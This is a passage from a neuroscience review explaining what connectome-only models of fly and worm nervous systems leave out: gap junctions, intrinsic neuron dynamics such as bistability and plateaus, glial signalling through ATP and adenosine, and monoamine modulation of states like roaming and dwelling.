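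Dye injection is too slow for a whole brain. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen suggest narrowing the search by combining RNA sequencing, which can identify cell types that make innexins, with a dense electron microscope map of which cells touch. Cells that touch and make compatible innexins may form junctions. The two researchers propose testing the idea on the ends of the fly's light-sensing cells, where the junctions are already known. At best, the method would produce a list of candidates, since two cells can touch and make compatible innexins without forming a junction.

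### What a fly model loses

The clearest loss is speed. When something looms towards a fly, a pair of very thick neurons called giant fibres can make the fly jump. *Shaking B Mediates Synaptic Coupling* (Pézier, Jezzini and colleagues, 2016) describes how each giant fibre runs from the brain to the thorax, where it connects to the jump muscle's motor neuron through both chemical synapses and shakB gap junctions. The motor neuron responds about 0.3 ms after the giant fibre fires. Shiu and colleagues give every chemical synapse a delay of 1.8 ms, which is six times as long.

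Muñoz Arias (2026) ran into this problem in *The cyborg fly* when he simulated the female and male maps of the whole nervous system with the same simple neurons. He added one-way gap junctions to the giant fibres by hand, and the jump motor neuron then followed every spike after 0.2 ms. But the motor neurons of the flight muscles followed at most half the spikes in the male, 4 to 5 ms late, and none in the female.

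Muñoz Arias added the gap junctions himself, so the fast response is not evidence that the map can predict such a response. It does show that the omission is easy to fix in a circuit whose junctions are already known from decades of experiments, but the junctions in most of the fly's brain are not known this well.

Gap junctions can also keep neurons stable, an effect that is harder to correct for in a model. Ammer's team recorded from VS and HS cells in flies without shakB. In 17 of 30 cells, the voltage oscillated at about 18 cycles per second, sometimes interrupted by much slower oscillations. None of the 21 cells from normal flies oscillated. Calcium levels also rose and fell slowly in the mutant cells, and restoring shakB in VS and HS cells alone stopped these calcium oscillations. They continued when the team blocked the cells' chemical inputs, so they originate inside the cells. The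 team suspects that gap junctions normally keep the cells steady by letting small voltage fluctuations drain into their neighbours.

The model of Shiu and colleagues does not have this instability, because its neurons lack the voltage-gated sodium channels that the oscillations depend on. It also lacks the gap junctions that control the instability, so adding realistic sodium channels alone might make its behaviour less like a fly's.

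VS and HS cells without shakB still distinguished the direction of motion as sharply as normal cells, although their responses were weaker. This may be one reason why the networks of Lappalainen and colleagues could predict direction preferences without gap junctions. However, Pokusaeva disrupted the junctions between HS cells and H2, a neuron on the other side of the brain, and concluded that HS cells need them to interpret motion across both eyes correctly. Frighetto, Dombrovski and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical synapses mediate visual approach behavior*, extend the evidence from single neurons to a behaviour, the fly's approach to objects it sees.

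A model without gap junctions may also get the timing between neurons wrong. Coupled neurons pull each other's voltages together, which often helps them fire in step. In the cockroach's daily clock, drugs that block gap junctions stop neurons from firing in sync. But coupling doesn't always produce rhythms, as the VS and HS cells show, so a modeller can't make up for missing junctions simply by adding synchrony.

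There is some evidence that a model can do well without gap junctions. Ammer and colleagues found particularly strong shakB staining in the subesophageal ganglion and antennal mechanosensory centre, which contain much of the feeding and grooming circuitry that Shiu's team simulated successfully. The junctions there may connect other cells, or may affect the timing and size of responses more than whether a neuron fires at all, which is mostly what the team tested. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts gap junctions among the features whose importance for a faithful simulation is still poorly understood. That seems right for the fly, because nobody can yet compare a whole-brain model that includes the real junctions with one that leaves them out.

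### The RMG hub

The contribution of gap junctions to an internal state is clearer in the worm. A pair of neurons called RMG connects through gap junctions to several kinds of sensory neuron. Of these, URX senses oxygen, ASK senses pheromones and food, and ASH and ADL detect harmful stimuli. Researchers call this arrangement a hub and spokes. According to Emmons, RMG also has chemical synapses onto more partners than any other neuron in the worm. A model with only chemical synapses would keep those outputs but lose the electrical links between the hub and its spokes.

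The circuit helps a worm respond to being at the surface, where it risks drying out or being eaten. Air is 21 percent oxygen, and buried spaces have less. At 21 percent, worms that respond strongly move faster and reverse less often, and they keep this up for at least two hours. *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* (Laurent, Soltesz and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a simple form of arousal.

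Destroying URX abolished the response to oxygen in RMG, the hub neuron. Stimulating RMG with light made worms move fast even at 7 percent oxygen, including worms whose oxygen sensors had been destroyed. It is less clear which connections carry the signal from URX to RMG, because the two are joined by both chemical synapses and gap junctions, and the experiments could not separate their contributions.

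*Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* summarises an earlier account in which RMG pools signals from its spokes and strengthens their responses in turn. Laurent's team expected the spokes to matter for the oxygen response too, but worms without ASK behaved normally, as did worms lacking both ASH and ADL. When ASH and ADL were present but lacked an ion channel that normally keeps them active, the worms responded only weakly to oxygen, so inactive spokes impaired the response more than missing ones did.

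The equation for gap junctions suggests why. In a simple example, a hub has two spokes, and each junction and the hub's own leak have a conductance of 1 nS. If spoke 1 is held 20 mV above the hub's resting voltage, the hub rises by 13.3 mV when spoke 2 is at the same voltage as spoke 1, and by 10 mV when spoke 2 is missing. The hub rises by only 6.7 mV when spoke 2 is present but at rest, because current drains from the hub into spoke 2. *A Gap Junction Circuit Enhances Processing of Coincident Mechanosensory Inputs* models the same kind of drain in another worm circuit, which detects touch on the nose.

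Laurent and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Restoring the ion channel in ASH or ADL rescued the response to oxygen even when a toxin prevented those neurons from releasing transmitter, so they probably helped RMG through gap junctions. But the drain should also lower RMG's activity, and the team saw no significant drop in calcium in its cell body. Strongly activating ASH did not raise RMG's calcium either. It is therefore still unclear what passes through the junctions, even though their locations are known. The effect may be confined to the area near the junctions, or the inactive spokes may draw off some other substance that RMG needs.

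The hub's effect also depends on NPR-1, a receptor for neuropeptides. The standard laboratory strain has a highly active version that differs by one amino acid from the version in many wild worms. Laboratory worms feed alone and barely change speed when oxygen levels change, while worms with the wild version gather in clumps. *The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes* reports that removing NPR-1 from the laboratory strain makes it clump too.

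Laurent's team found that the active receptor reduced RMG's calcium response only slightly. However, stimulating RMG with light had little effect on the movement of worms with the active receptor and a strong effect on worms without it. The team concluded that NPR-1 acts mostly after calcium has entered the cell, probably by limiting what RMG releases, including neuropeptides. A simulation could therefore include every gap junction and get RMG's activity roughly right, but still wrongly predict that a worm with the active receptor would be aroused.

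This circuit also affects gene expression. *Feeding State, Insulin and NPR-1 Modulate Chemoreceptor Gene Expression* found that NPR-1 in RMG changes the activity of a receptor gene in ADL, and that this requires gap junction proteins. Some of the relevant junctions are outside the nervous system. In *Gap junctional communication in the intestine affects social feeding behavior*, Calabro and Peters (2026) found that worms lacking an innexin used by gut cells clump together more than normal worms. Genetic tests link the change to NPR-1 and to FLP-21, a neuropeptide that activates NPR-1.

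## The electrical behaviour of single neurons, and glia

A gap junction is a connection between two neurons, so a map made from sharper images could include it. But even a perfect list of connections would not show how each neuron responds to the current that reaches it, because that depends on the ion channels in its membrane. It also would not show what glia do. These non-neuronal cells control the fluid around neurons and send chemical signals of their own.

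### How ion channels shape a response

An ion channel is a protein pore that lets charged particles through the membrane. Some channels are always open and produce the leak in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Others open or close as the voltage changes, and different neurons have different mixtures of them.

Most spikes start when a rise in voltage opens sodium channels. Sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. After about a millisecond, the sodium channels close by themselves and potassium channels open. Potassium ions flow out, which brings the voltage back down. The spike is about the same size whether the input barely reached threshold or far exceeded it.

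A neuron with too few of these channels gives a graded response, in which its voltage and transmitter release rise and fall smoothly with the input. Other neurons have channels that open with voltage but are slow to close, so a short input can set off a plateau potential, a raised voltage that outlasts the input. A neuron is bistable if it can stay at either of two voltages until something disturbs it. Some neurons also fire spontaneously, because currents through their own channels raise the voltage to threshold without any input.

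Muscles can also produce plateaus. In the worm's throat muscle, a short input from a pair of motor neurons can raise the voltage to nearly +40 mV for hundreds of milliseconds, according to *An unusual potassium conductance protects Caenorhabditis elegans pharyngeal muscle rhythms*. The plateau gives calcium time to enter and make the muscle contract, which is how the worm pumps in food.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscope images contain very little information about which channels a neuron has or where they are. Shiu and colleagues therefore had no basis in the fly map for giving different neurons different electrical behaviour.

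### Spikes and plateaus in the worm

Biologists used to think that worm neurons did not spike, but recordings showed that AWA, a pair of smell neurons that guide the worm towards food, does. Most worm neurons lack voltage-gated sodium channels, but AWA can spike using calcium channels instead, as Morrison and Young (2025) explain in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*.

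Two motor neurons that control the worm's gut, AVL and DVB, also fire calcium spikes. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* reports that each upward spike in AVL comes with a downward one, carried by a potassium channel that opens as the voltage falls. The spikes seem to travel along AVL's axon and trigger spikes in DVB through a gap junction, coordinating the steps of defecation. A wiring diagram can show that AVL and DVB are connected, but not that AVL sends all-or-nothing pulses while most of its neighbours send graded signals.

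RMD, a neuron that helps move the head, rests at about −70 mV but can also hold a plateau at about −35 mV. Researchers study this sort of behaviour with a voltage clamp, which holds a neuron at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. Repeating the measurement at many voltages shows where the neuron would settle if left alone.

### A neuron that holds on to a brief input

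Morrison and Young approximate the voltage-clamp curve for RMD with a cubic equation:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\frac{1}{8000}(V+70)(V+60)(V+50)+I$$

Here $V$ is the voltage in millivolts and $I$ is the input. Without input, the voltage stops changing at −70, −60 and −50 mV. The middle value is unstable, so the voltage falls to −70 mV if it starts just below −60 mV and climbs to −50 mV if it starts just above. The equation puts the upper state 15 mV below the recorded plateau, so it captures the kind of behaviour better than the exact voltages.

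Suppose the neuron is at −70 mV and a brief input raises it by 8 mV, to −62. When the input ends, the voltage falls back to −70. If the input raises it by 12 mV, to −58, the voltage keeps rising after the input ends and settles at −50. It stays there until something lowers it by more than 10 mV. The slightly larger input has caused a lasting change in the cell without changing any synapse.

A neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model can't do this. If an input raises its voltage by 6 mV, just short of threshold, the rise decays with a time constant of 20 ms once the input has faded, and only 0.04 mV is left after 100 ms. A larger input makes the neuron fire and then return to rest.

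A network of such neurons could still hold on to an input if the neurons excited each other in a loop, so a connectome-only model can have some short-term memory, but only in its connections. Cutting a link in the loop might erase the memory, whereas a bistable neuron could stay in the same state even after losing all its inputs. A model that uses the wrong mechanism could match an animal's normal behaviour but wrongly predict the effect of silencing a neuron.

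Morrison and Young used the same kind of equation in a network of 15 neurons that drive the worm forwards or backwards. They wrote it in terms of calcium brightness, because whole-brain imaging records that rather than voltage. For neuron $i$, the part that describes its own behaviour is

$$f_i(x_i)=-2(x_i+0.8)(x_i-0.1)(x_i-1)+d_i$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness and $d_i$ is a bias that differs from neuron to neuron. With no bias, the neuron has a low state at −0.8 and a high state at 1. Solving for the turning points of the cubic shows that a bias above about 0.56 removes the low state, so the neuron is active unless something inhibits it. A bias below about −0.56 removes the high state. Depending on this one number, a neuron is on by default, off by default, or able to hold either state.

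The model kept the worm's mapped connections. Morrison and Young fitted its biases, synapse signs and synapse strengths to 22 sets of whole-brain recordings. They also supplied the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input. The activity of the simulated neurons then switched between the patterns for forward and backward crawling at irregular times, much as it does in the worm.

Bistable neurons may not fully explain the model's realistic switching, since Morrison and Young attribute much of it to the recorded input. The fit also gave some connections the opposite sign from other work. For example, it made the connection from RIM to AVA inhibitory, while a prediction from gene expression had made it excitatory. Realistic switching is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right components.

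Fitting a model also can't produce behaviour that its equations don't allow. Lappalainen and colleagues fitted a time constant and a resting voltage for each type of fly neuron, and no choice of those two values makes a single neuron bistable. This may not matter much for detecting motion, but it could matter a lot for maintaining a state that has to last.

### Activity without a stimulus

The fly's VS and HS cells oscillate when they lose their gap junctions, an insect example of activity that comes from a cell's own channels. The link to behaviour is clearer in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where a pair of neurons called B63 triggers the mouthpart movements the animal uses to search for food. *Sodium-mediated plateau potentials in an identified decisional neuron* shows that B63 produces plateau potentials that depend on sodium currents. B63 also has a slow rhythm of its own, which drugs can separate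 from the plateaus, so the two depend on different sets of channels.

*Organelle calcium-derived voltage oscillations in pacemaker neurons drive the motor program* describes recordings from the neuron B63 in 26 preparations of the ganglia that control feeding, removed from the animal and left unstimulated. The neuron's voltage drifted upwards repeatedly. Many of these rises were too small to have any effect, some caused isolated spikes, and others triggered a plateau and the motor pattern for one complete bite. These motor patterns occurred at irregular intervals of tens of seconds to several minutes.

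Nothing like this can happen in the model of Shiu and colleagues, because its neurons don't fire without input. Slugs are only distantly related to flies, so B63 is weak evidence of how common such neurons are in insects. But it shows that a search for food can begin inside a neuron, without a stimulus.

### How little has been measured

Few worm neurons have well-measured electrical properties. *A Model of the Intracellular Response of an Olfactory Neuron* notes that the cells' small size limits electrical recordings. *Biophysical modeling of C. elegans neurons* builds model neurons from the currents through individual types of channel, using RMD and the smell neuron AWC-ON as test cases. It describes a huge number of the worm's biophysical mechanisms as uncharacterised.

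Morrison and Young faced the same shortage. They gave all 15 of their neurons the same shape of curve, based on voltage-clamp recordings from neurons such as RMD, which is not one of the 15. Calcium imaging covers far more cells, but no formula converts the brightness it measures directly into voltage. Morrison and Young also left out PVC and DVA, two neuron types with strong connections to the crawling circuit, because the imaging data did not include them.

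### What glia do around a synapse

Astrocytes are branching glial cells whose fine tips wrap around synapses. Much of what biologists know about them comes from vertebrates. According to *Dysregulation of Astrocytic ATP/Adenosine Release in the Hippocampus*, astrocytes remove glutamate and potassium from the fluid between cells, turn used transmitter into raw material for more, and control how much space chemicals have to diffuse through. Fly astrocytes do at least some of this. *Drosophila Glia* names two of their transporters, EAAT1 for glutamate and GAT for GABA.

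Clearing a transmitter ends its signal and keeps it from spreading to other synapses. Clearing potassium keeps neurons from becoming too excitable. Each spike lets some potassium out of the neuron, and the voltage at which potassium stops flowing depends on its concentration on either side of the membrane. At 25°C this voltage is

$$E_K\approx 25.7\,\ln\frac{[K]_{\text{out}}}{[K]_{\text{in}}}\ \text{mV}$$

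Doubling the potassium concentration outside a neuron raises potassium's equilibrium potential by about 18 mV. The neuron's resting voltage rises by less, because other ions also leak through the membrane. But neurons in the model of Shiu and colleagues rest only 7 mV below their firing threshold, so even part of that shift would change which of them fire.

That model fixes the resting voltage and the rate at which synaptic input fades, which amounts to assuming that glia keep conditions the same around every synapse. This assumption is reasonable for a one-second test of feeding in which few neurons are active, but less safe for a seizure or any lasting state in which glial clearance changes.

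Two findings from vertebrates link clearance to such states. *Elevated preoptic brain activity in zebrafish glial glycine transporter mutants* (Venincasa, Randlett and colleagues, 2021) connects lethargy-like behaviour in zebrafish with mutations in a glial transporter for the transmitter glycine. In rodents, changes in a glial glutamate transporter altered the firing of the lateral habenula, a region that is overactive in depression, and produced depression-like behaviour. *Habenula bibliometrics* reviews this work and reports that nobody has yet shown how the faulty transporter affects behaviour.

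### Fish that give up

Glia also respond to signals from neurons and affect neurons in turn. *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (Mu, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) reports an example in larval zebrafish, which swim in the direction of a moving scene to hold their position.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) describe a version of the experiment in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*. They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected stripes that drifted forwards beneath it. At first, whenever the fish swam, a computer moved the stripes backwards, as if the fish were moving forwards. Then they turned this feedback off, so swimming no longer changed what the fish saw. The fish struggled harder for a while, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

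Mu's team traced giving up to a chain of cells in the hindbrain. When swimming fails, neurons release noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which raises calcium in radial astroglia, the zebrafish counterpart of astrocytes. The calcium builds up over failed attempts, and the glia then activate inhibitory neurons called L-MO, which suppress swimming. The team found that the calcium rise was both necessary and sufficient for the fish to give up, and that stimulating the glia with light made fish stop swimming.

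This left open how a glial cell, which doesn't fire spikes, could activate L-MO. Chen's team suspected ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy but can also release as a signal. Fluorescent sensors showed ATP rising outside the glia during futile swimming, shortly after calcium rose inside them. Every glial calcium event came with a rise in ATP, but activity in neurons did not reliably predict one. Stimulating glia raised ATP even when a drug had blocked the neurons' spikes.

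ATP does not seem to act on L-MO directly, because blocking its main receptors didn't stop fish from giving up. Enzymes outside the cells convert ATP into adenosine. Blocking one of these enzymes made fish give up less, as did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, and a drug that blocks one type of these receptors, A2B. Caffeine left the struggling unchanged but shortened the L-MO activity that followed.

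Several of these drugs could have acted on other targets, and the L-MO recordings with caffeine came from only five fish. The best evidence against a side effect comes from a genetic experiment in which Chen's team made only the glia produce a pump that removes calcium. The pump reduced the release of ATP, and the fish spent less time passive.

The noradrenaline neurons also release glutamate at ordinary synapses, so a model built from a zebrafish connectome would include some of their effects. But it would lack the route through glia, ATP and adenosine, even if it included every synapse onto L-MO. The fish's increased effort before giving up depends partly on a second set of noradrenaline receptors, which a wiring map doesn't show either. Someone might take giving up after repeated failure as a marker of a bad state. These experiments don't test whether the fish feel anything, but they show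 that the behaviour depends on cells that a connectome-only model leaves out.

### Noradrenaline and synapses in the mouse

In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, a companion to the zebrafish study, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a similar route in mice. They recorded from slices of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Noradrenaline made transmitter release fail more often, but the response to each successful release stayed the same size. In the product $n\times p\times q$ used earlier for synaptic strength, noradrenaline lowered $p$, the probability of release. The number of synapses did not change, so a connectome would look the same before and after.

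For decades most researchers assumed that noradrenaline weakened synapses by binding to receptors on neurons. Lefton's team deleted the relevant receptor gene from neurons, and noradrenaline weakened the synapses as much as before. When they deleted it from astrocytes, noradrenaline had no effect. Neither deletion was complete. DNA tests showed that intact copies of the gene fell by 46 percent in the targeted neurons and 37 percent in the targeted astrocytes. The neuron result would be easy to doubt on its own, but the smaller loss in astrocytes was enough to abolish the effect.

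Adenosine carries the signal in the mouse too. Noradrenaline had no effect when the team added an enzyme that destroys adenosine, or when they used mice that cannot convert ATP outside cells into adenosine. Adding adenosine directly still weakened the synapses in those mice. But the final step differs between the two animals. In the mouse, adenosine acts on A1 receptors and reduces transmitter release, while in the fish it acts through A2B receptors and activates inhibitory neurons. A modeller who knew only that a brain uses adenosine could not predict its effect.

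These results bear on an old dispute about whether signals from astrocytes matter in a healthy brain. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes earlier experiments in slices of mouse hippocampus that raised astrocyte calcium through an artificial receptor, or reduced it by deleting a gene, and found no notable change in excitatory synapses. It suggests that the way researchers stimulate astrocytes may explain the conflicting results. Lefton and colleagues strengthened their case by using the cells' own receptor and silencing astrocyte calcium in three ways, but their evidence still comes from slices and one kind of synapse. The fish experiments add support by linking a similar pathway to behaviour in a living animal.

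### How far this holds for flies and worms

Flies use octopamine and tyramine where vertebrates use noradrenaline. The first experimental evidence that a modulator acts directly through astroglia came from flies, according to *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function*. In fly larvae, smells and touch cause neurons to release octopamine and tyramine, which raise calcium in astrocytes. *TrpML-mediated astrocyte microdomain Ca2+ transients regulate astrocyte–tracheal interactions* summarises work in which researchers removed the receptor for these modulators from astrocytes alone. Octopamine and tyramine could then no longer silence certain dopamine neurons, and the larvae responded differently to chemicals and touch.

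The general point therefore applies to insects too. A fly model could include octopamine and tyramine and still get their effects wrong if it had them act only on neurons. The size of the error in the adult brain is less clear, because these experiments used larvae and the whole-brain models are of adults.

Glia also affect thirst, a state closer to hunger or pain. *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* reports that D-serine, a signalling molecule released by glia, promotes thirst-directed behaviour in flies. Adding glia to a model would take more than one extra rule, because astrocytes can respond differently to the same signal. When the researchers applied glutamate to the brain and blocked spikes in the neurons, calcium rose in some astrocytes, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest, within a single fly.

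The worm has only 56 glial cells, most of which belong to sense organs, so a modeller can't assume from this evidence that they relay modulators as astrocytes do in fish, mice and flies.

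## Monoamines and behavioural state

Astrocytes relay part of the effect of noradrenaline and octopamine, but monoamines also act on neurons directly. The main ones in worms and flies are dopamine, serotonin, octopamine and tyramine. A few neurons release each one, many neurons respond, and the response can last for minutes. This makes monoamines well suited to shifting a whole nervous system into a different state, such as arousal. A model in which every signal fades within milliseconds has no obvious way to represent them.

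### How monoamines act

Neurons release monoamines at synapses and also from sites that face no particular partner cell. The molecules spread through the fluid between cells until they reach a receptor, an enzyme breaks them down, or a transporter takes them back into a neuron. Their effect therefore depends on where neurons release them and how fast cells clear them away, as *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* points out. An electron microscope image shows little of how monoamines are released, spread and cleared.

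Some monoamine receptors are ion channels, which respond within milliseconds, but most are G-protein-coupled receptors. When a monoamine binds to one of these, the receptor activates a G protein inside the cell, which raises or lowers the level of a messenger molecule such as cyclic AMP. The messenger controls enzymes that modify ion channels or the machinery for releasing transmitter. This process can take seconds or longer, and its effects can outlast the monoamine that started it.

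Two kinds of change can follow. The neuron may become more or less excitable, for instance because some of its potassium channels close and a smaller input then brings it to threshold. Or its synapses may become stronger or weaker. In the notation of the fly model, the second kind of change replaces the fixed weight $w_{ji}$ with

$$w_{ji}^{\text{eff}}(t)=m(t)\,w_{ji}$$

where $m(t)$ is 1 without the modulator and drifts up or down over seconds or minutes. An ordinary synapse adds to a neuron's voltage, whereas this kind of modulation multiplies what other synapses add. If those synapses are silent there is nothing to multiply, so the neuron stays at rest however much of the monoamine reaches it.

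### Several circuits in one wiring diagram

The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters. Simulations by Prinz and colleagues showed that different parameter settings can produce the same rhythm. Conversely, the same neurons with the same synapses can produce different rhythms when different modulators reach them, and a neuron can switch from one rhythm to another.

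Suppose neuron C receives synapses from P, which fires in a fast rhythm, and from G, which fires in a slow one. A burst from either raises C's voltage by 6 mV, but C needs a 7 mV rise to fire. One modulator makes P's synapses 25 percent stronger, so each burst from P now raises C's voltage by 7.5 mV and C fires in the fast rhythm. Another modulator does the same for G's synapses, and C fires in the slow rhythm. With neither modulator, C fires only when bursts from P and G overlap.

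A connectome shows the synapses from both P and G, but not which rhythm C follows at a given moment. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that studies of this ganglion and of the worm show wiring limits the possible mechanisms without determining which one is at work.

### The worm's monoamine map

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has few enough neurons that biologists can list which ones make a monoamine and which have a receptor for it. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used such lists to build a map in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They compiled published data on where 16 monoamine receptors occur, and located another dopamine receptor themselves with a fluorescent marker. They then linked every neuron that releases a monoamine to every neuron with a matching receptor, however far apart the two were. Earlier experiments had shown that dopamine and serotonin released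 in the head can affect motor neurons in the tail.

| Monoamine | Releasing neurons | Neurons with a receptor | Links | Links with no synapse or gap junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin | 6 | 82 | 490 | 93% |
| Dopamine | 8 | 147 | 1,168 | 97% |
| Octopamine | 2 | 28 | 54 | 100% |
| Tyramine | 2 | 114 | 228 | 95% |
| All four | 18 | 235 | 1,940 | 96% |

Only 80 of the 1,940 monoamine links coincide with a chemical synapse or gap junction. The share that don't, 96 percent, depends partly on the team's assumption that a released monoamine can reach every neuron with a matching receptor. Under that assumption, two tyramine neurons and 114 neurons with a tyramine receptor give 228 links. If some receptors are out of range, the true number of links is smaller.

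A different count does not depend on this assumption. Of the 235 neurons with a monoamine receptor, 78 percent receive no synapse from any neuron that releases a matching monoamine. If the receptors on those neurons respond to monoamines from other neurons, the signal must be extrasynaptic.

The worm's two tyramine neurons, called RIM, synapse onto 20 other neurons, but only 7 of those have a known tyramine receptor. RIM also releases another transmitter, which could explain its synapses onto the other 13. The dopamine and octopamine neurons are not known to release any other classical transmitter, yet many of their synaptic partners also lack a known receptor. Bentley and colleagues suggest that these synapses might use peptides or undiscovered receptors, or might not work as synapses at all. So a synapse from a dopamine neuron isn't good evidence that dopamine affects the neuron that receives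 it.

The map also leaves the strength and sign of most links unknown. For example, some motor neurons carry both an excitatory and an inhibitory dopamine receptor. Even so, the map shows how much the wiring diagram omits. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports that the worm's monoamine network is about as dense as its synaptic network, and that its neuropeptide network is more than ten times denser than either.

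### Roaming and dwelling

Receptor maps show which neurons a monoamine could affect, but researchers have to interfere with the monoamine to learn what it does. A worm on a lawn of bacteria alternates between roaming, when it moves fast and seldom turns, and dwelling, when it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area. Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, found that the amount of food around the worm tightly controls how it divides its time between the two. Worms roam more when food is scarce or poor. *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes roaming as an aroused state.

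To find out what controls the switch, Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, screened 57 mutant strains, each lacking one receptor or gap junction component. They left single worms on a lawn for 16 hours and counted how many of 86 grid squares their tracks entered. Six strains behaved differently from normal worms. One of these strains lacked MOD-1, a chloride channel that inhibits neurons when serotonin opens it, and explored more than usual. Worms that couldn't make serotonin also explored more, while worms that were slow to clear it explored less.

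Ben Arous and colleagues had reported that worms without serotonin dwell more. Flavell's team thinks the earlier strain probably carried a second mutation.

The team then filmed normal worms for 90 minutes each and used a statistical model to divide their movements into the two states. Dwelling bouts lasted about eight minutes on average. About 85 percent of roaming bouts belonged to a short type averaging 75 seconds, and the rest averaged almost nine minutes. In worms without MOD-1, roaming bouts were longer and most dwelling bouts lasted only about a minute.

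Experiments with light showed that serotonin neurons can trigger the switch. One minute of activation made 70 percent of roaming worms start dwelling, compared with 19 percent of controls. Silencing the same neurons made 24 percent of dwelling worms start roaming, compared with 3 percent of controls. Two minutes of silencing the neurons that carry MOD-1, which imitates serotonin's effect on them, made dwelling bouts already under way last eight minutes longer than usual.

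The neuropeptide PDF (pigment dispersing factor) has the opposite effect. Worms without its receptor had long dwelling bouts and short roaming bouts. The receptor raises cyclic AMP, so the team gave the neurons that carry the receptor an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP in blue light. After a minute of light, 77 percent of dwelling worms started roaming, compared with 11 percent of controls.

The serotonin came from two pairs of neurons, NSM in the throat and HSN in the middle of the body, and acted on neurons called AIY, ASI and RIF. None of the serotonin or PDF links the team inferred matches a synapse in the wiring diagram. A connectome-only model of the worm would therefore lack a direct route from NSM to the neurons that serotonin inhibits. Even with that route added, a model that treated serotonin as excitatory, as Shiu's team does for the fly, would wrongly predict that serotonin makes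 worms roam.

But the wiring may contribute more to roaming and dwelling than these experiments suggest, because worms lacking both MOD-1 and the PDF receptor still did both, in short bouts. Something else must produce these behaviours, and fast synapses are an obvious candidate. A model built on wiring might therefore switch between the two states but get their durations badly wrong.

The modulators also affect the neurons that release them. *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states* reports that NSM is active in long bouts during dwelling and inactive during roaming. In worms without serotonin, NSM's activity was less persistent. In worms without the PDF receptor, NSM was sometimes active at the same time as the neurons that normally drive roaming. A researcher who fits a wiring-only model to recordings of NSM could therefore attribute its persistent activity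 to synapses, even though that persistence partly depends on serotonin.

Serotonin's effect may also depend on which neuron releases it. *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions*, a review, reports that serotonin from a third pair of neurons, ADF, promotes roaming. Flavell and colleagues saw no change in exploration when they stopped ADF from making serotonin, so this effect may depend on test conditions.

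### Six receptors for one transmitter

MOD-1 is one of six known serotonin receptors in the worm. Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*, worked out how the six act together. They bred 64 strains of worm, one for each possible combination of the receptors present or absent, and used light to activate NSM in each. The worms had no food, so that other food signals could not slow them. NSM releases serotonin next to the nerve ring, a bundle containing fibres from 196 neurons.

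Activating NSM slowed normal worms but not worms that lacked serotonin or all six of its receptors. Three receptors (MOD-1, SER-4 and LGC-50) could each cause slowing on their own. The other three had little effect alone but changed the response to the first three. Adding up the receptors' separate contributions only partly predicted the strains' behaviour. Predicting it well also required including 18 interactions between receptors.

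Worms with only MOD-1 stayed slow for as long as NSM was active, while worms with only SER-4 slowed briefly and then sped up again. The team then swapped the two receptors, putting each in the neurons that normally carry the other. The time course depended on the neurons rather than the receptor, with MOD-1 producing only brief slowing in SER-4's usual neurons. This suggests that modellers could explain a lot by adding a map of receptor locations to the wiring diagram, even without the exact chemistry of each receptor.

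Dag's team mapped serotonin receptors in the worm and found at least one in 52 of its 118 neuron classes. They also recorded activity across the brains of seven worms that found and ate food. About 45 percent of the recorded neurons followed either NSM's activity or its rate of change. Neurons with serotonin receptors were more likely to do so, but some without any receptor did too, especially if many of their synapses came from neurons that followed NSM. Serotonin's effects therefore seem to spread through ordinary synapses as well. These recordings show correlations, so some of the neurons may have been responding to the food itself.

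Hunger also changed the response. Worms that had gone three hours without food stayed slow for longer when the team activated NSM. The receptors were still in almost exactly the same neurons, and their overall production had not changed measurably. Yet removing one of them, SER-5, could increase slowing in fed worms and reduce it in hungry ones. So a model with the complete wiring and receptor map would still need some record of when the worm last ate.

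### Dopamine and serotonin in the fly model

The fly connectome shows how many synapses dopamine neurons make and which neurons receive them, but not which dopamine receptors the receiving neurons carry, how far dopamine spreads beyond the synapse, or its tonic level (the background concentration).

Shiu and colleagues fill these gaps by treating dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons like any other excitatory neurons, with the same millisecond timing. If such a neuron has 100 synapses onto a resting target, one spike raises the target's voltage by 4.3 mV at the peak, and 0.06 mV remains after a tenth of a second. With 200 synapses, a single spike would make a silent target fire, which a modulator that only changes the strength of other inputs could not do. The tonic modulator level is effectively zero because the model is silent at rest.

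The positive sign given to all these neurons is also doubtful. In flies, dopamine generally promotes waking and serotonin promotes sleep, though dopamine can raise or lower arousal depending on the context. A single sign doesn't capture these differences, or the difference between dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment.

The feeding experiments by Shiu's team barely tested this weakness. In one set of their simulations, only about 5 percent of the 613 neurons that responded to taste were predicted to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The model could represent these neurons poorly and still predict most proboscis movements.

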